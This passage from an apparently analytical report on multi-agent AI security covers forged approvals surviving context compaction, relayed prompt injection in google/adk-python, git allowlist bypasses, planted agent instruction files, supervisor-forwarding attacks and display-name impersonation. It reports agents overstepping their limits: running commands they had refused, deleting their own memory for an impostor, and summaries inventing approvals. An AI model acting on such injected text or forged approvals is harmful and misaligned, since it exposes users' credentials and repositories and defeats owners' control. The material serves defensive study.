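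The study also includes a live test of the complete pi program. A scripted user asked the agent to fix a failing test, and the agent fetched a setup guide from the attacker's server. Each poisoned run was paired with a clean run in which the guide lacked the forged line. In 3 of 6 poisoned runs, the agent refused the setup command before compaction and ran it afterwards. This happened in none of the 5 clean runs.

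There was a sixth clean run, in which the agent ran the command before any compaction took place. It does not count towards the 0%, but it does mean that the agent sometimes ran the command with no forgery at all. Even without that run, the difference could be luck. If the forged line had no effect, the chance that all three executions would fall among the six poisoned runs is

$$\binom{6}{3}\Big/\binom{11}{3}=\frac{20}{165}\approx 0.12$$

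The results also depended on the user's next message. In the runs reported here, the user asked what came next. A bare "ok" led to no executions in three attempts, and a mildly urgent message led to executions both with and without the forgery. The live rate of about 50% therefore comes from the wording that most clearly separated runs with the forgery from runs without it.

In one recorded run, the summary reversed the agent's own decision. The agent read all 220 lines of the setup script and refused to run it, objecting that it made an unencrypted download and registered the computer with an outside service. The summary kept these objections as facts about the script but added that the user had now approved it. The user asked what was next, and two seconds later the agent ran the script.

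In a further experiment, every transcript contained a careful refusal of this kind. The agent ran the command in only 1 of 40 runs with a forgery (the paper reports 1 of 50, which includes ten clean runs). The forgeries included fake test results, which summarisers sometimes exposed by comparing them with the real ones in the transcript. The summarisers had no similar way to check whether the user had approved the command.

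A planted restriction can also do damage. When an instruction to leave a folder alone was forged, the agent's plans avoided the folder in 92% of runs, compared with 98% when the user had actually given it and 6% when there was no such instruction. A dishonest supplier might use the same trick to keep its invoices out of an audit.

### Which remedies remove the forged label?

Gemini CLI's summarising prompt includes a rule against following instructions found in the conversation. Gemini CLI keeps roles separate, so Dabirsiaghi tested the rule by applying its prompt to flattened conversations. Laundering fell from 53% to 46% with Anthropic's model, a relative drop of about 13%, and from 83% to 62% with OpenAI's, a relative drop of about 25%. The paper's comparison of defences leaves out the best result, about 30% with a model from Zhipu. A rule about following instructions probably has limited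 effect because the summariser is recording what it treats as the user's permission.

A check in ordinary code did better. Even a flattening harness holds the user's real messages in memory, so after the model writes the summary, the code can compare each claim it attributes to the user with those messages and with the untrusted text. If the claim more closely resembles the untrusted text, the code marks it as unattributed. At the recommended setting, this caught 77% of laundered approvals and wrongly marked 2% of legitimate claims. A stricter setting caught 82% and wrongly marked 9%.

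The code can't require an exact match, because good summaries paraphrase. An exact-match version demoted 72–100% of the legitimate content. The 2% figure comes from only four clean sessions, and nobody has yet tested the check against an attacker who imitates the user's wording.

The more direct repair is to escape the labels before flattening the conversation, or not to flatten it. Either change removes the defect because the attacker can no longer forge a label. The harnesses that keep roles separate laundered the approval in none of their 60 combined runs. Dabirsiaghi did not test escaping separately, but infers its effect from the runs without a forged label. In those runs, laundering fell to 6% with pi's prompt but was still 28% with Gemini CLI's prompt when the rule was removed. So even after the repair, a summariser may sometimes mistake a stranger's words for the user's.

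### How far the result carries over to two agents

*Compaction Laundering* concerns one agent summarising for itself. None of its experiments tests a summarising agent that reports to a separate audit agent, and its percentages are not estimates for the purchasing department.

Like the audit agent, though, the agent that acted on the summary in the staged experiments had not seen the original conversation. The live agent had read the script and refused it once, and in some runs that refusal remained after compaction and stopped the attack. An audit agent that only receives reports has no earlier refusal to protect it.

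A compaction summary reaches the agent as its own memory, with an approval attributed to its own user, whereas a report comes from another agent. In the experiments on peer influence, models gave more weight to text labelled as their own earlier output. The audit agent's harness could also apply a simpler rule than a coding agent's. Suppliers have no authority to approve commands, so the harness can refuse any approval that arrives in a report. But a coding agent's user often gives real approvals in the same conversation as the attacker's text.

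Separate role fields would probably help less between agents. They can show the summarising agent's model which text came from a document, but the summarising agent is the only author of the report, so the report's text has to include the supplier's name.

Developers also use text labels to build some handoffs between agents. *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production* (Lin, 2025), a post about Google's Agent Development Kit, explains why. Models have only system, user and assistant roles, which don't distinguish one assistant from another. When one agent takes over from another, the kit may therefore rewrite the earlier agent's messages as background text with a tag naming their author. Otherwise the new agent might treat the earlier agent's actions as its own. *Handoffs*, a reference page for OpenAI's agent toolkit, documents an option that puts the earlier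 conversation into a single assistant message between text markers. Designs like these need the same escaping as a compaction summary.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a sub-agent could forge such a label in three coding agents. The sub-agent wrote a false sender's name into its own report. Claude Code indented the report and rewrote the false label, and Gemini CLI wrapped the report in a data format that kept the label inside the quoted text. Codex CLI put the report unchanged under a plain-text label, so the false sender line looked the same as a real one. Yet Codex is one of the harnesses that kept roles separate during compaction and laundered nothing, so developers evidently need to check each path by which text enters an agent's context. The test examined only the labels, so it is not known whether a model would have acted on the false name.

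### Forged records that load as the user's words

Separate role fields can also be forged in the file that stores them. Coding agents save a transcript of each session so the user can resume it later. Li and colleagues added a forged record to this file in the transcript's own format. When the session resumed, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI each loaded the record into the model's input as a user message in 8 of 8 runs. They ignored records in the wrong format in all 6 runs, so they were checking a record's format but not who had written it.

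Escaping labels would not stop this attack, because it involves no summariser and the forged record has a proper user field. The attacker needs write access to the user's files, which a supplier with only an email address doesn't have. But Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite their own transcripts when running in a mode that skips permission checks. If a planted instruction led such an agent to edit its transcript once, the next session could begin with a message the user never sent. The researchers used harmless text and did not measure how often a model would act on it.

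### Restrictions that disappear without an attacker

A summary can lose a restriction even when nobody is attacking the system. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separate such losses from deliberate tampering because the remedies differ. Signing a list of requirements protects it from later changes but cannot restore a requirement the list never contained.

In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured how much information was lost in handoffs between agents, using 36 invented workplace scenarios. Each scenario contained facts that the next agent needed and restrictions on private information, such as a request to leave a medical appointment out of a report. A model scored how well the handoff preserved each item, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully preserved).

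| Model | Restrictions, ordinary handoffs | Restrictions, 25-word limit | Working facts, 25-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

Under the 25-word limit, between 25% and 39% of the restrictions disappeared completely, while none of the working facts did. Twenty-five words is a tight limit for an audit report, and the scores for ordinary handoffs are much better. But a summary of several hundred invoices may give each one no more than 25 words.

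One possible explanation is that models treat restrictions as background. Wang and colleagues tested this by labelling the same text as instructions instead of context. The change had no consistent effect, which is a reason not to rely on a heading such as "important" to preserve a restriction.

The wording of a restriction greatly affected how often the next agent disclosed private information. GPT-5-mini disclosed it in 44 of 48 cases with no restriction and in 35 with a vague request to "use discretion". Asking it to consider not disclosing the information reduced this to 6, and forbidding disclosure reduced it to 2. A separate field listing who could see each fact reduced leaks to 0 of 48 in two models. But the researchers had filled in this list from the correct answers, and when they reversed its entries, GPT-5-mini again leaked in 44 of 48 cases.

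A summary can also weaken a restriction without removing it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies agents that choose an action from a handoff without seeing the full policy. Under the paper's baseline rules, an explicit block makes the agent choose a permitted alternative, but a caveat doesn't stop it from taking the restricted action. If a summary changes "payment must wait for approval" to "approval may still be outstanding", it still mentions the approval but no longer blocks the payment.

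Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, studied facts that determine which rule applies. Their agents checked bank customers, working alone, in a fixed pipeline, or as an orchestrator with sub-agents. The table covers cases where a relevant fact had to pass through two handoffs, and gives the share of these facts that an agent found but a later handoff dropped.

| Model | Single agent | Pipeline | Orchestrator and sub-agents |
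|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 (0%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 (0%) | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The single agent's zero was guaranteed, since it had no handoff in which to lose anything. The gap between the two models is more informative, because it suggests that better summarisers can avoid most of the loss. The agents handled only 8 of 596 cases correctly and within policy, so we can learn little from the study about systems that a bank would use.

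The deciding agent failed to refer customers for review when a handoff dropped a sign of risk, and it referred customers who should have passed when a handoff dropped evidence that a suspicious name match was a coincidence. An audit agent that treats every gap as suspicious would miss fewer risky customers but refer more who should have passed.

These losses can build up even if every summary looks reasonable. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes an underwriter who approves an application after a chain of summaries has removed four of five relevant facts. Nobody invented anything or exceeded their authority, and even a careful underwriter would have made the same decision given the same file.

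### Approvals that the summariser invents

Summaries can also add a permission that nobody gave. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) gave small open models record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks with no attacker involved. Each task had a separate list of what the agent was allowed to do, so Chu could check the agent's handoff summaries against it.

In one set of about 2,100 summaries, two AI readers confirmed a false approval in 0.1% of those by Qwen3-8B and 1.3% of those by gpt-oss-20b. They confirmed invented restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4%, respectively. These rates may be too low because the readers saw only summaries that a program had flagged. Human readers judged a small sample and found false statements more often than the AI readers did.

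Of 42 false approvals in the later test sets, 18 followed an approval that someone had given and then withdrawn. Another 21 followed a comment by a person with no authority to approve anything, such as a remark that small changes to scheduled jobs "don't need approval". This is the gate B mistake again, without a forged label.

Chu tested whether the false approvals mattered by replacing the sentences that contained them with neutral filler and rerunning the next agent from the same point. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Chu chose the pooled test behind the larger drop after seeing the data, so the smaller drop may be closer to the true effect.

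Vague instructions partly caused the invented restrictions. The agents' own instructions included the sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with one explaining where approval requirements come from. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and the agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before.

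## What has happened in deployed systems?

Most of the experiments so far used agents that researchers had set up for the purpose. There is less evidence from systems in everyday use, and it comes largely from disclosures, in which a security researcher finds a flaw, reports it to the system's owner and later publishes an account. These disclosures show that real products have the purchasing department's weak point, but none reports an attacker using one agent to command another.

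### A public agent that could call a private one

The most fully documented case concerns google/adk-python, the public GitHub repository for Google's Agent Development Kit for Python. On GitHub, anyone can open an issue to report a problem or a pull request to propose a code change, and the project's maintainers decide which changes to merge. GitHub also runs workflows, which are automated jobs that start in response to events in the repository, such as a new comment.

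*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a report for Pillar Security, describes two groups of agents in this repository. In the first, a triage agent read pull requests from the public. It had three tools, to fetch a pull request's details, label it and comment on it. The second group answered requests and reviewed code for the maintainers. An agent in this group started when somebody posted a comment beginning with its name.

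The maintainers' workflows accepted such comments only from accounts with a recognised role in the project, so a stranger could not start these agents directly. But the triage agent posted its comments through adk-bot, an ordinary user account with the role of collaborator. If a stranger could get the triage agent to begin a comment with the name of one of the maintainers' agents, the workflow would accept it and start that agent with the rest of the comment as its prompt.

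Lisichkin tested this on a copy he built in his own project, with one of his own accounts in the role of adk-bot. At first the triage agent ignored his planted request, which he attributes to its instructions to apply the project's contributor guidelines. He then wrote a pull request that seemed to meet those guidelines, with a summary of the change and the output of passing tests. At the end he added a note claiming that triage normally hands changes of this kind to the automated reviewer. The triage agent posted the comment he requested in the note, and the maintainers' agent started. The stranger's delivery note also presented the attacker's step as part of the reader's job.

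The maintainers' agent was supposed to use only a limited set of GitHub operations, but in the test it listed a tool for running shell commands. Lisichkin first thought the model's claim was false. He then found that the configuration lacked the setting that restricts an agent's tools, so the agent could run any command. An attacker could use that to copy the workflow's GitHub token, a credential for acting on the repository, from the machine where the agent ran.

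This token could not change code, but it could edit other people's comments and submit or dismiss reviews. Lisichkin used these permissions to build an attack. The attacker opens a pull request that mixes a real fix with malicious code and waits until a collaborator asks for a review. The attacker then opens a second pull request containing the planted text. The hijacked agent edits the collaborator's comment on the malicious change so that the collaborator seems to welcome the change and request an automated check. It then posts an approving review under the name of GitHub's automation account and replaces the label asking for review with one that marks the change as approved. A maintainer who opens the malicious pull request sees a record of a review that never took place. Lisichkin staged this with his own accounts and did not try it on Google's repository.

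### Why the identity check passed

The check on the commenter worked as its programmers intended. The workflow correctly identified the account that had posted the comment and the account's role. The attack was a relayed injection, like the stranger's delivery note. When the check ran, nobody had forged a message or stolen a password.

The maintainers assumed that a comment from a collaborator's account expresses a collaborator's decision. That was safe until they gave such an account to an agent that reads text from the public. GitHub has separate kinds of identity for bots and applications, and Lisichkin recommends that agents get their own, with narrow permissions. If the triage agent had had its own identity, the maintainers could have left it off the list of accounts that may start the private agents. It would have been just as easy to manipulate, though, and the attack would still have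 worked if the maintainers had added it to the list for convenience.

Lisichkin also argues that no agent should be able to trigger a more powerful one without passing a control that a prompt injection cannot forge. In this repository the trigger was a comment, and posting comments was one of the few things the triage agent could do. The purchasing department has the same problem, because a report starts the audit and the summarising agent's only job is to write reports.

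### An allowlist with two programs on it

Over the weekend after Lisichkin's discovery, the maintainers added two more agents with a similar setup. One analysed issues and pull requests that outsiders opened. The other wrote a fix for an issue when a collaborator commented with a certain command. The analysing agent also commented through adk-bot, so an outsider could open an issue that made it post the command and start the fixing agent.

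This time the maintainers had restricted the commands that the agent could run. They used an allowlist, which names what is permitted and refuses everything else. It contained two programs: git, which manages versions of code, and gh, GitHub's own command-line program. A filter also rejected any command with characters that could attach a second command to the first. Lisichkin found three weaknesses:

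- Git can start other programs. Some of its settings name a script or command to run, and an attacker can supply such a setting in a command that begins with an approved name and contains no forbidden character.
- The restrictions covered commands but not the agent's tools for writing files. The agent could write a script with any contents and then have git run it.
- Both programs already held adk-bot's token, so an attacker could misuse the account through permitted commands, with no need to get around anything.

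A stricter filter could stop git from launching other programs. It would do much less to limit how the token can be used, because the two programs are meant to change things on GitHub. Allowlisting a program allows everything it can do with the credentials it has.

The machine that ran the fixing agent held three credentials: adk-bot's token, a Google API key, and a key to a Google Cloud service account (an account used by programs rather than people). Lisichkin recorded a video in which a planted issue leads to the theft of adk-bot's token.

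It is less clear how much a thief could have done with these credentials. The workflow declared permission to write to the repository, but that setting applies only to a token that GitHub generates for each run. The workflow instead used adk-bot's long-lived token, whose permissions outsiders could not see. Lisichkin thinks the token was probably of an older type, which can be broad or narrow in scope, and accepts that he could not tell whether a thief could have pushed code straight into the main version. His timeline nevertheless calls the token "broadly scoped", a stronger claim than his analysis supports.

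### What Google fixed and why it paid nothing

| | Comment that started the maintainers' agent | Issue that started the fixing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2 June 2026 | 5 June 2026 |
| Demonstrated | In a test copy, a planted pull request started the private agent. Lisichkin also staged the forged review. | A video shows a planted issue leading to the theft of adk-bot's token. |
| Inferred | A maintainer would believe the forged review and merge the malicious code. | The stolen credentials might have allowed serious damage. |
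| Google's assessment | A maintainer still had to merge the change. | Impact was reduced, because code passes a further internal review before it enters the codebase. |
| Outcome | Google hardened the repository and credited Pillar, but paid no reward. | Google confirmed a fix on 21 July. A decision on a reward was still pending when Pillar published on 3 August. |

Google's reward panel explained its decision on the first report by noting that the repository does not merge changes automatically after a bot's review. It added, "We don't reward vulnerability reports that require social engineering" (attacks that depend on deceiving a person).

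The maintainer's decision is a real barrier, because someone who reads the malicious code may recognise it whatever the comments say. But the attack forges the record that maintainers use to judge how closely to read a change, and a maintainer who believes a colleague and an automated reviewer have both approved it may well read it faster. Nobody tried the forged review on an unsuspecting maintainer, so the size of this effect is unknown.

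On the second report, Google confirmed that the service account's key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for building AI applications. The key belonged to a project that Google used only to manage its GitHub work, which would have limited the damage.

Before Lisichkin's first report, another researcher had made the real triage agent print a harmless marker in a public pull request. Lisichkin later gave Google a log of other people's injection attempts against the agent. He does not report that anyone used either path to attack the project.

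### Was it the first case?

Pillar calls this "the first practical, real-world case of agent-to-agent exploitation" in a production system. The repository, the agents and their faulty configuration were real. But Lisichkin made one agent trigger the other in his own copy of the repository, so he showed that a production system could be exploited, but not that anyone had exploited one.

Attacks from one agent to another also predate this case, so "first" is best read as Pillar's own description. The Cornell experiments with AutoGen and Crew AI date from 2025. According to the professional magazine PECB Insights, the security company Palo Alto Networks published an attack called agent session smuggling in October 2025. The magazine discusses it as a risk of Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol from Google that lets agents delegate tasks to one another. Disclosures in 2025 about agents from ServiceNow,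 a business software company, may be a closer precedent because they concern a commercial product.

### Agents that ran the code they were inspecting

The agents in google/adk-python were there to carry out requests, while the audit agent's job is to check things. The closest published case to the audit agent is a demonstration called Friendly Fire, which gives some reason to doubt that telling an agent to look for problems makes it harder to fool.

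Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now, a research institute, asked agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI to check whether someone else's code was safe to use, a task the companies often advertise. The untrusted material contained planted instructions, and the agents ran an attacker's commands on the user's computer despite their built-in safeguards. Sandle (2026) covered the work in July 2026 in *AI security tools can be manipulated into running malware, researchers warn*.

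Like the inspecting agents in Friendly Fire, the audit agent examines claims that may come from an adversary, and it may treat running a command as part of a thorough inspection. The main difference is that Friendly Fire involved no summarising agent, and the inspecting agents opened the untrusted code themselves.

A company might let its audit agent read the suppliers' original documents to recover the context that summaries lose. But a stranger's text would then reach the agent directly, as the planted instructions reached the agents in Friendly Fire.

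AI Now's policy brief gives no success rates or model versions, so it shows that the attack is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is. It recommends against using any agent that takes in untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. It extends this advice to agents whose output goes to an automated pipeline that does not clean its input. The advice covers the audit agent because it has a command line. It also covers the summarising agent, which cannot run anything but sends its reports to such a pipeline.

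The brief also concludes that agents are unfit for safety-critical and national security work, but one demonstration is weak evidence for that. A stronger case would need data on how often such attacks succeed against properly contained agents. AI Now also expects human approval to help little, because people who must approve many commands under time pressure tend to stop reading them. The brief reports no use of the attack by criminals or states.

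A related case offers evidence of a real attacker, though it involved only one agent. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a file that the company Forever Security found on a customer's computer. Coding agents read this kind of file for a project's instructions, and this one contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious software package. Forever's software blocked the installation. Nobody knows how the file got there, but Forever found that a website can save such a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval.

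In Forever's tests, Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts if the user had already worked in the folder and so marked it as trusted. Most of these tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. The planted file is 13 kilobytes long and reads like dull engineering guidance. Codex refuses a short request to install a package, so here too the way a command is presented affects whether an agent complies.

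Forever also wrote its own file for Anthropic's Claude Code, with instructions to change a setting so that the agent's traffic, including the user's login token, went through an attacker's server. Claude Code complied about half the time. The two rates come from different attacks, so they can't be used to rank the products. The file was also meant to make Claude Code start a helper agent, which would immediately connect through the attacker's server. This let the researchers run code in the same session in about a fifth of tests. An attack on one agent can therefore produce a second agent that takes its directions from the attacker.

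### A supervisor that forwarded the attacker's words

If a system has a chat window, an attacker may be able to use that instead of planting anything. *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes such an attack on an application built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for creating agents and combining them into teams. In a Bedrock team, either a supervisor agent receives every request and divides the work among collaborator agents, or a router sends simple requests straight to a collaborator and only the complicated ones to the supervisor.

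The researchers used a sample application that Amazon provides for training. In it, a supervisor agent directs three collaborator agents, which forecast energy consumption, advise on solar panels and reduce peaks in demand. The attacker was an ordinary user typing into the chat window.

The researchers first had to find out whether the application's router or its supervisor was handling their messages. They wrote a message whose effect depended on either a phrase found only in the router's standard instructions or a tool that only the supervisor has, and the reply showed which of the two had handled it. Next they needed to know which collaborators existed. The supervisor was instructed not to disclose its agents or tools, so the researchers asked generally what the team could do, and the answer was detailed enough to identify each agent's purpose. They then addressed a message to one collaborator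 and told the supervisor to pass it on word for word.

Forwarding text word for word preserves what summaries lose, but here it helped the attacker, because the collaborator still received the message from its supervisor. Exact wording protects the receiving agent only if a reliable record of who wrote it arrives as well.

The collaborators disclosed paraphrases of their instructions and described their tools, including the inputs each tool expects. In the most serious test, the solar panel agent opened a support ticket requesting a refund and free credits for the attacker. Its ticket tool was meant for panel faults that the agent could not resolve, but according to the log, the agent called it with the attacker's text. A ticket is only a request, so any loss would depend on the person or system handling tickets.

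The test covered one model, Amazon Nova Premier, with standard instructions and Bedrock's protections switched off. Unit 42 found no flaw in Bedrock itself, and Bedrock's built-in filter for prompt attacks stopped every attack once the researchers turned it on. An attacker could try rewording the messages to get past the filter, so this result is weaker evidence that it would stop other attacks. The researchers worked only in their own accounts and do not mention any real attackers using the method.

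### Mohiuddin's findings and the argument over "protocol pivoting"

A company may use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools and data, alongside A2A, which connects agents to one another. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, describes an attack on systems that combine protocols in this way, which he calls "protocol pivoting". The attacker enters through one protocol and exploits the trust between components to reach something available only through another.

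*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, an Internet-Draft that Mohiuddin published under the name Syed (2026), describes an attack involving two agents. The first agent reads a planted instruction that leads it to use an MCP tool on an internal company service. It then delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which inherits the trust placed in the first. The second agent deals with an outside service in the first agent's name.

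In October 2026, news outlets reported that Mohiuddin had found such problems in real organisations. Infobae lists JPMorgan Chase, the software companies Rapid7 and Weaviate, and French government bodies, and reports that the work took five months. The reports give severity scores for two flaws, one in a Google product and one in a Rapid7 product.

Google's flaw was in versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540*, the entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws, explains that the toolbox cleaned the input it received but did not check where web redirects led. A planted prompt could therefore supply an address that redirected the toolbox, for example to an internal service that the attacker could not reach from outside. This is called server-side request forgery. MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted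 HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) reports that Google itself assigned the flaw its catalogue number, so its existence is not in dispute.

OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, gives a high severity score of 8.0 out of 10. The code behind the score marks exploitation as unreported. Rapid7's flaw scored only 2.7. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, reports that it was in a bulk data export tool and let an attacker insert data into a query. Antipov also reports that Google fixed its flaw in version 1.5.0. Rapid7 has fixed its flaw too.

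These scores rate mistakes in two servers, not the danger from agents that trust one another. A single hijacked agent with access to Google's toolbox could have triggered the redirect, and so could a person who controlled the right input. A message from another agent is only one way to deliver that input.

Less public evidence exists for the chain of agents than for the server flaws. Mohiuddin writes in his June draft that he tried his scanner for weak MCP servers only on test setups and leaves trials on production systems for later. The October reports describe demonstrations on systems connected with the named organisations. The entries for the Google flaw confirm the weakness in the toolbox, but they do not establish that an instruction passed from agent to agent inside any of those organisations. The news reports do not identify an attacker who has used the technique.

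Researchers also disagree about whether protocol pivoting is new. *Protocol Pivoting*, Mohiuddin's May 2026 preprint, calls it "a new attack class" and describes three scenarios. In the first, an attacker gains privileges by moving from MCP to A2A, because agents trust delegated tasks. In the second, a malicious agent impersonates a legitimate one to gain access to MCP tools. In the third, text that arrives through one protocol changes an agent's behaviour in another. In the Russian article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, however, Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec describes the technique as essentially a form of prompt injection.

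Vervier seems right about the mechanism. Two of the scenarios are relayed injections or closely resemble them, and impersonating an agent is spoofing. Mohiuddin himself claims less in the June draft than in the preprint. In the draft, he calls protocol pivoting a "pattern", acknowledges related work on attacks that move within MCP, and limits his contribution to movement between protocols.

The name may still be useful to people who defend such systems, because one team can secure MCP and another can secure A2A while the path between the two stays unprotected. A similar gap existed in google/adk-python, although no agent protocol was involved. Its maintainers had limited what the triage agent could do and who could call the private agents, but the stranger's instruction could still pass from the triage agent to the private agents in an ordinary comment.

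## How can an agent prove who it is, and how is that proof forged?

In google/adk-python, the workflow correctly identified the account behind each comment, but the attack still worked. Many multi-agent systems do not even check who sent a message, and accept whatever name appears at the top.

A forger has several ways to pass for the summarising agent, and each needs a different remedy.

| Forgery | Example in the purchasing department | Remedy |
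|---|---|---|
| Self-reported name | An outsider posts a report under the summarising agent's name | An identity that the harness verifies |
| Stolen or shared key | A thief copies the password that all the company's agents use | A separate, short-lived key for each agent |
| Alteration in transit | Someone changes "400 valves" to "40 valves" on the way | A signature over the whole message |
| Replay | Someone resends last month's genuine report | A number that works only once, and an expiry time |
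| Misuse of delegated rights | An agent uses a permission from one task in another | A token that names the user, the agent and the task |

### An agent that trusted a display name

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave twenty researchers two weeks to try to break a small group of agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to chat, email, stored memory and a command line. Each agent talked to people and other agents on the chat service Discord, and had an owner who was supposed to have the final say over it.

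One researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of the owner of an agent called Ash. In a channel where Ash and the researcher had already talked, Ash noticed that the account's user ID was still the researcher's and refused to obey. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation and accepted the researcher as Chris based on the name and tone. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, took a new name and reassigned administrative access.

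Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent user ID to the agent's instructions. The check would be safer still if the harness compared the sender's ID with the owner's in ordinary code before the model read the message, because a persuasive tone has no effect on that comparison.

A researcher later used the same trick to make Ash email its whole contact list a made-up accusation against someone. Lab members were asking about the message within minutes.

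Two other agents, Doug and Mira, refused an impostor for a poor reason. A researcher emailed them from his own address, claimed to be their owner, Andy, and warned that someone had stolen Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents called this an attempt at manipulation. They then checked on Discord, received a reply from Andy's account saying it was still him, and treated that as proof. If the warning had been true, the thief would have given the same answer. Each agent also took the other's agreement as more evidence, though both relied on the same Discord account.

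The researcher offered other evidence, such as a photograph. Doug objected that accepting it would mean "letting you define what counts as proof". That is a good objection, but an owner who really has lost an account would then have no way to prove their identity. The proof has to depend on something the owner and the agent arranged before the dispute, and that someone who stole the account would not also control.

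*Agents of Chaos* collects cases and gives no success rates. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one of them thought of using the private channel. The team also ignored OpenClaw's advice to keep untrusted people off the agents' chat channels. The impostors were all people, but an agent that identifies its owner by display name can be fooled the same way by another program using that name.

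### Proving possession of a secret

The usual improvement on a name is a secret that the sender is given and the receiver checks for. The simplest is an API key, a long random string that the sender includes in every request and the receiver compares with a stored copy. A match proves that the sender knows the key, but anyone who sees one request can copy the key and use it in their own.

HMAC, a standard way of computing a check value from a message and a secret key, avoids sending the secret. It uses a hash function $H$, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The sender computes

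$$\text{tag}=H\big((K\oplus \text{opad})\,\|\,H((K\oplus \text{ipad})\,\|\,m)\big)$$

where $K$ is the secret key, $m$ is the message, opad and ipad are fixed patterns, $\oplus$ combines two strings bit by bit and $\|$ joins them end to end. The receiver, who has the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the tags. If they match, somebody with the key produced exactly this message.

A valid HMAC shows that someone with the shared key created it, but that could be the receiver. If ten agents share one HMAC key, each can pose as any of the others. Giving every pair its own key prevents this, but ten agents then need $10\times 9/2=45$ keys.

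A digital signature avoids the problem by splitting the key in two. In Ed25519, a widely used scheme, the signer keeps a secret number $a$ and publishes $A=aB$, where $B$ is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Calculating $A$ from $a$ is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to get from $A$ back to $a$. To sign a message $m$, the signer derives a fresh secret number $r$, computes $R=rB$ and then

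$$S=r+H(R,A,m)\,a$$

with the arithmetic done modulo a fixed prime. The signature is the pair $(R,S)$, and anyone with the public key can test whether

$$SB=R+H(R,A,m)\,A$$

For a genuine signature, both sides equal $(r+H(R,A,m)\,a)B$. Changing one word of the message changes the hash, so the two sides no longer match. The audit agent can check the summarising agent's signatures with $A$ but can't produce them, so a signed report is evidence the audit agent couldn't have fabricated. Ten agents need ten key pairs.

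Mutual TLS applies the same idea to a connection. In ordinary TLS, which encrypts https connections, the server presents a certificate, a statement signed by a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a particular name. The server then proves during the opening exchange that it holds the matching private key. In mutual TLS, the client does the same, so each side verifies the other's identity. But this proof applies only to the connection. Once the audit agent's harness has put the report into a queue or passed it to another program, nothing attached to the report shows who sent it.

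### When somebody else has the key

All these methods fail if a thief gets the key. A theft does more harm when a company gives several agents one credential, as Google's maintainers did with the adk-bot account. The log then shows the same name whichever agent acted, and cancelling the stolen credential stops all of them.

Workload identity gives each running program its own credential. SPIFFE is an open standard for this. When the summarising agent starts, a service on the same machine typically inspects its process and queries the platform for details such as its container image and the account it runs under. If these match an entry that an administrator has registered, the service gives the program a certificate or signed token in its own name. The credential often expires within an hour, and the program fetches a new one automatically.

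Short-lived credentials help mainly against copies that leak through logs, backups or code repositories, because a thief has little time to use them. An attacker who stays on the machine can keep collecting new ones. The credential also identifies the program, so two agents that run in one process will normally share an identity, and an agent whose instructions an attacker has rewritten can still obtain the credential.

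Agents from different companies may have no issuer in common. Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) are a W3C standard designed for such cases. Each DID points to a document listing public keys, and an agent proves that it controls the DID by signing a fresh challenge with a matching private key. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares four protocols and reports that the Agent Network Protocol uses DIDs, whereas A2A relies on OAuth and signed web tokens. A DID lets the audit agent recognise a supplier's agent that it has dealt with before, but it does not show who runs that agent, because with many kinds of DID anyone can create as many as they like.

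### Changed and repeated messages

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle. Without taking over any agent, the attacker intercepts the messages sent to one chosen agent and uses a language model to write replacements that suit the conversation. The model adjusts each new attempt based on how earlier ones went. The goal is to get the chosen agent to spread the attacker's purpose to the others through its own messages.

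Encrypting the connection keeps out an attacker on the network. But messages between agents often pass through a gateway or message queue that decrypts them before passing them on, and an attacker there can still alter them. A signature that stays with the message reveals the change, unless the attacker can also reach the signing key. If all the agents run inside one program, anyone who can rewrite their messages can probably read their keys too.

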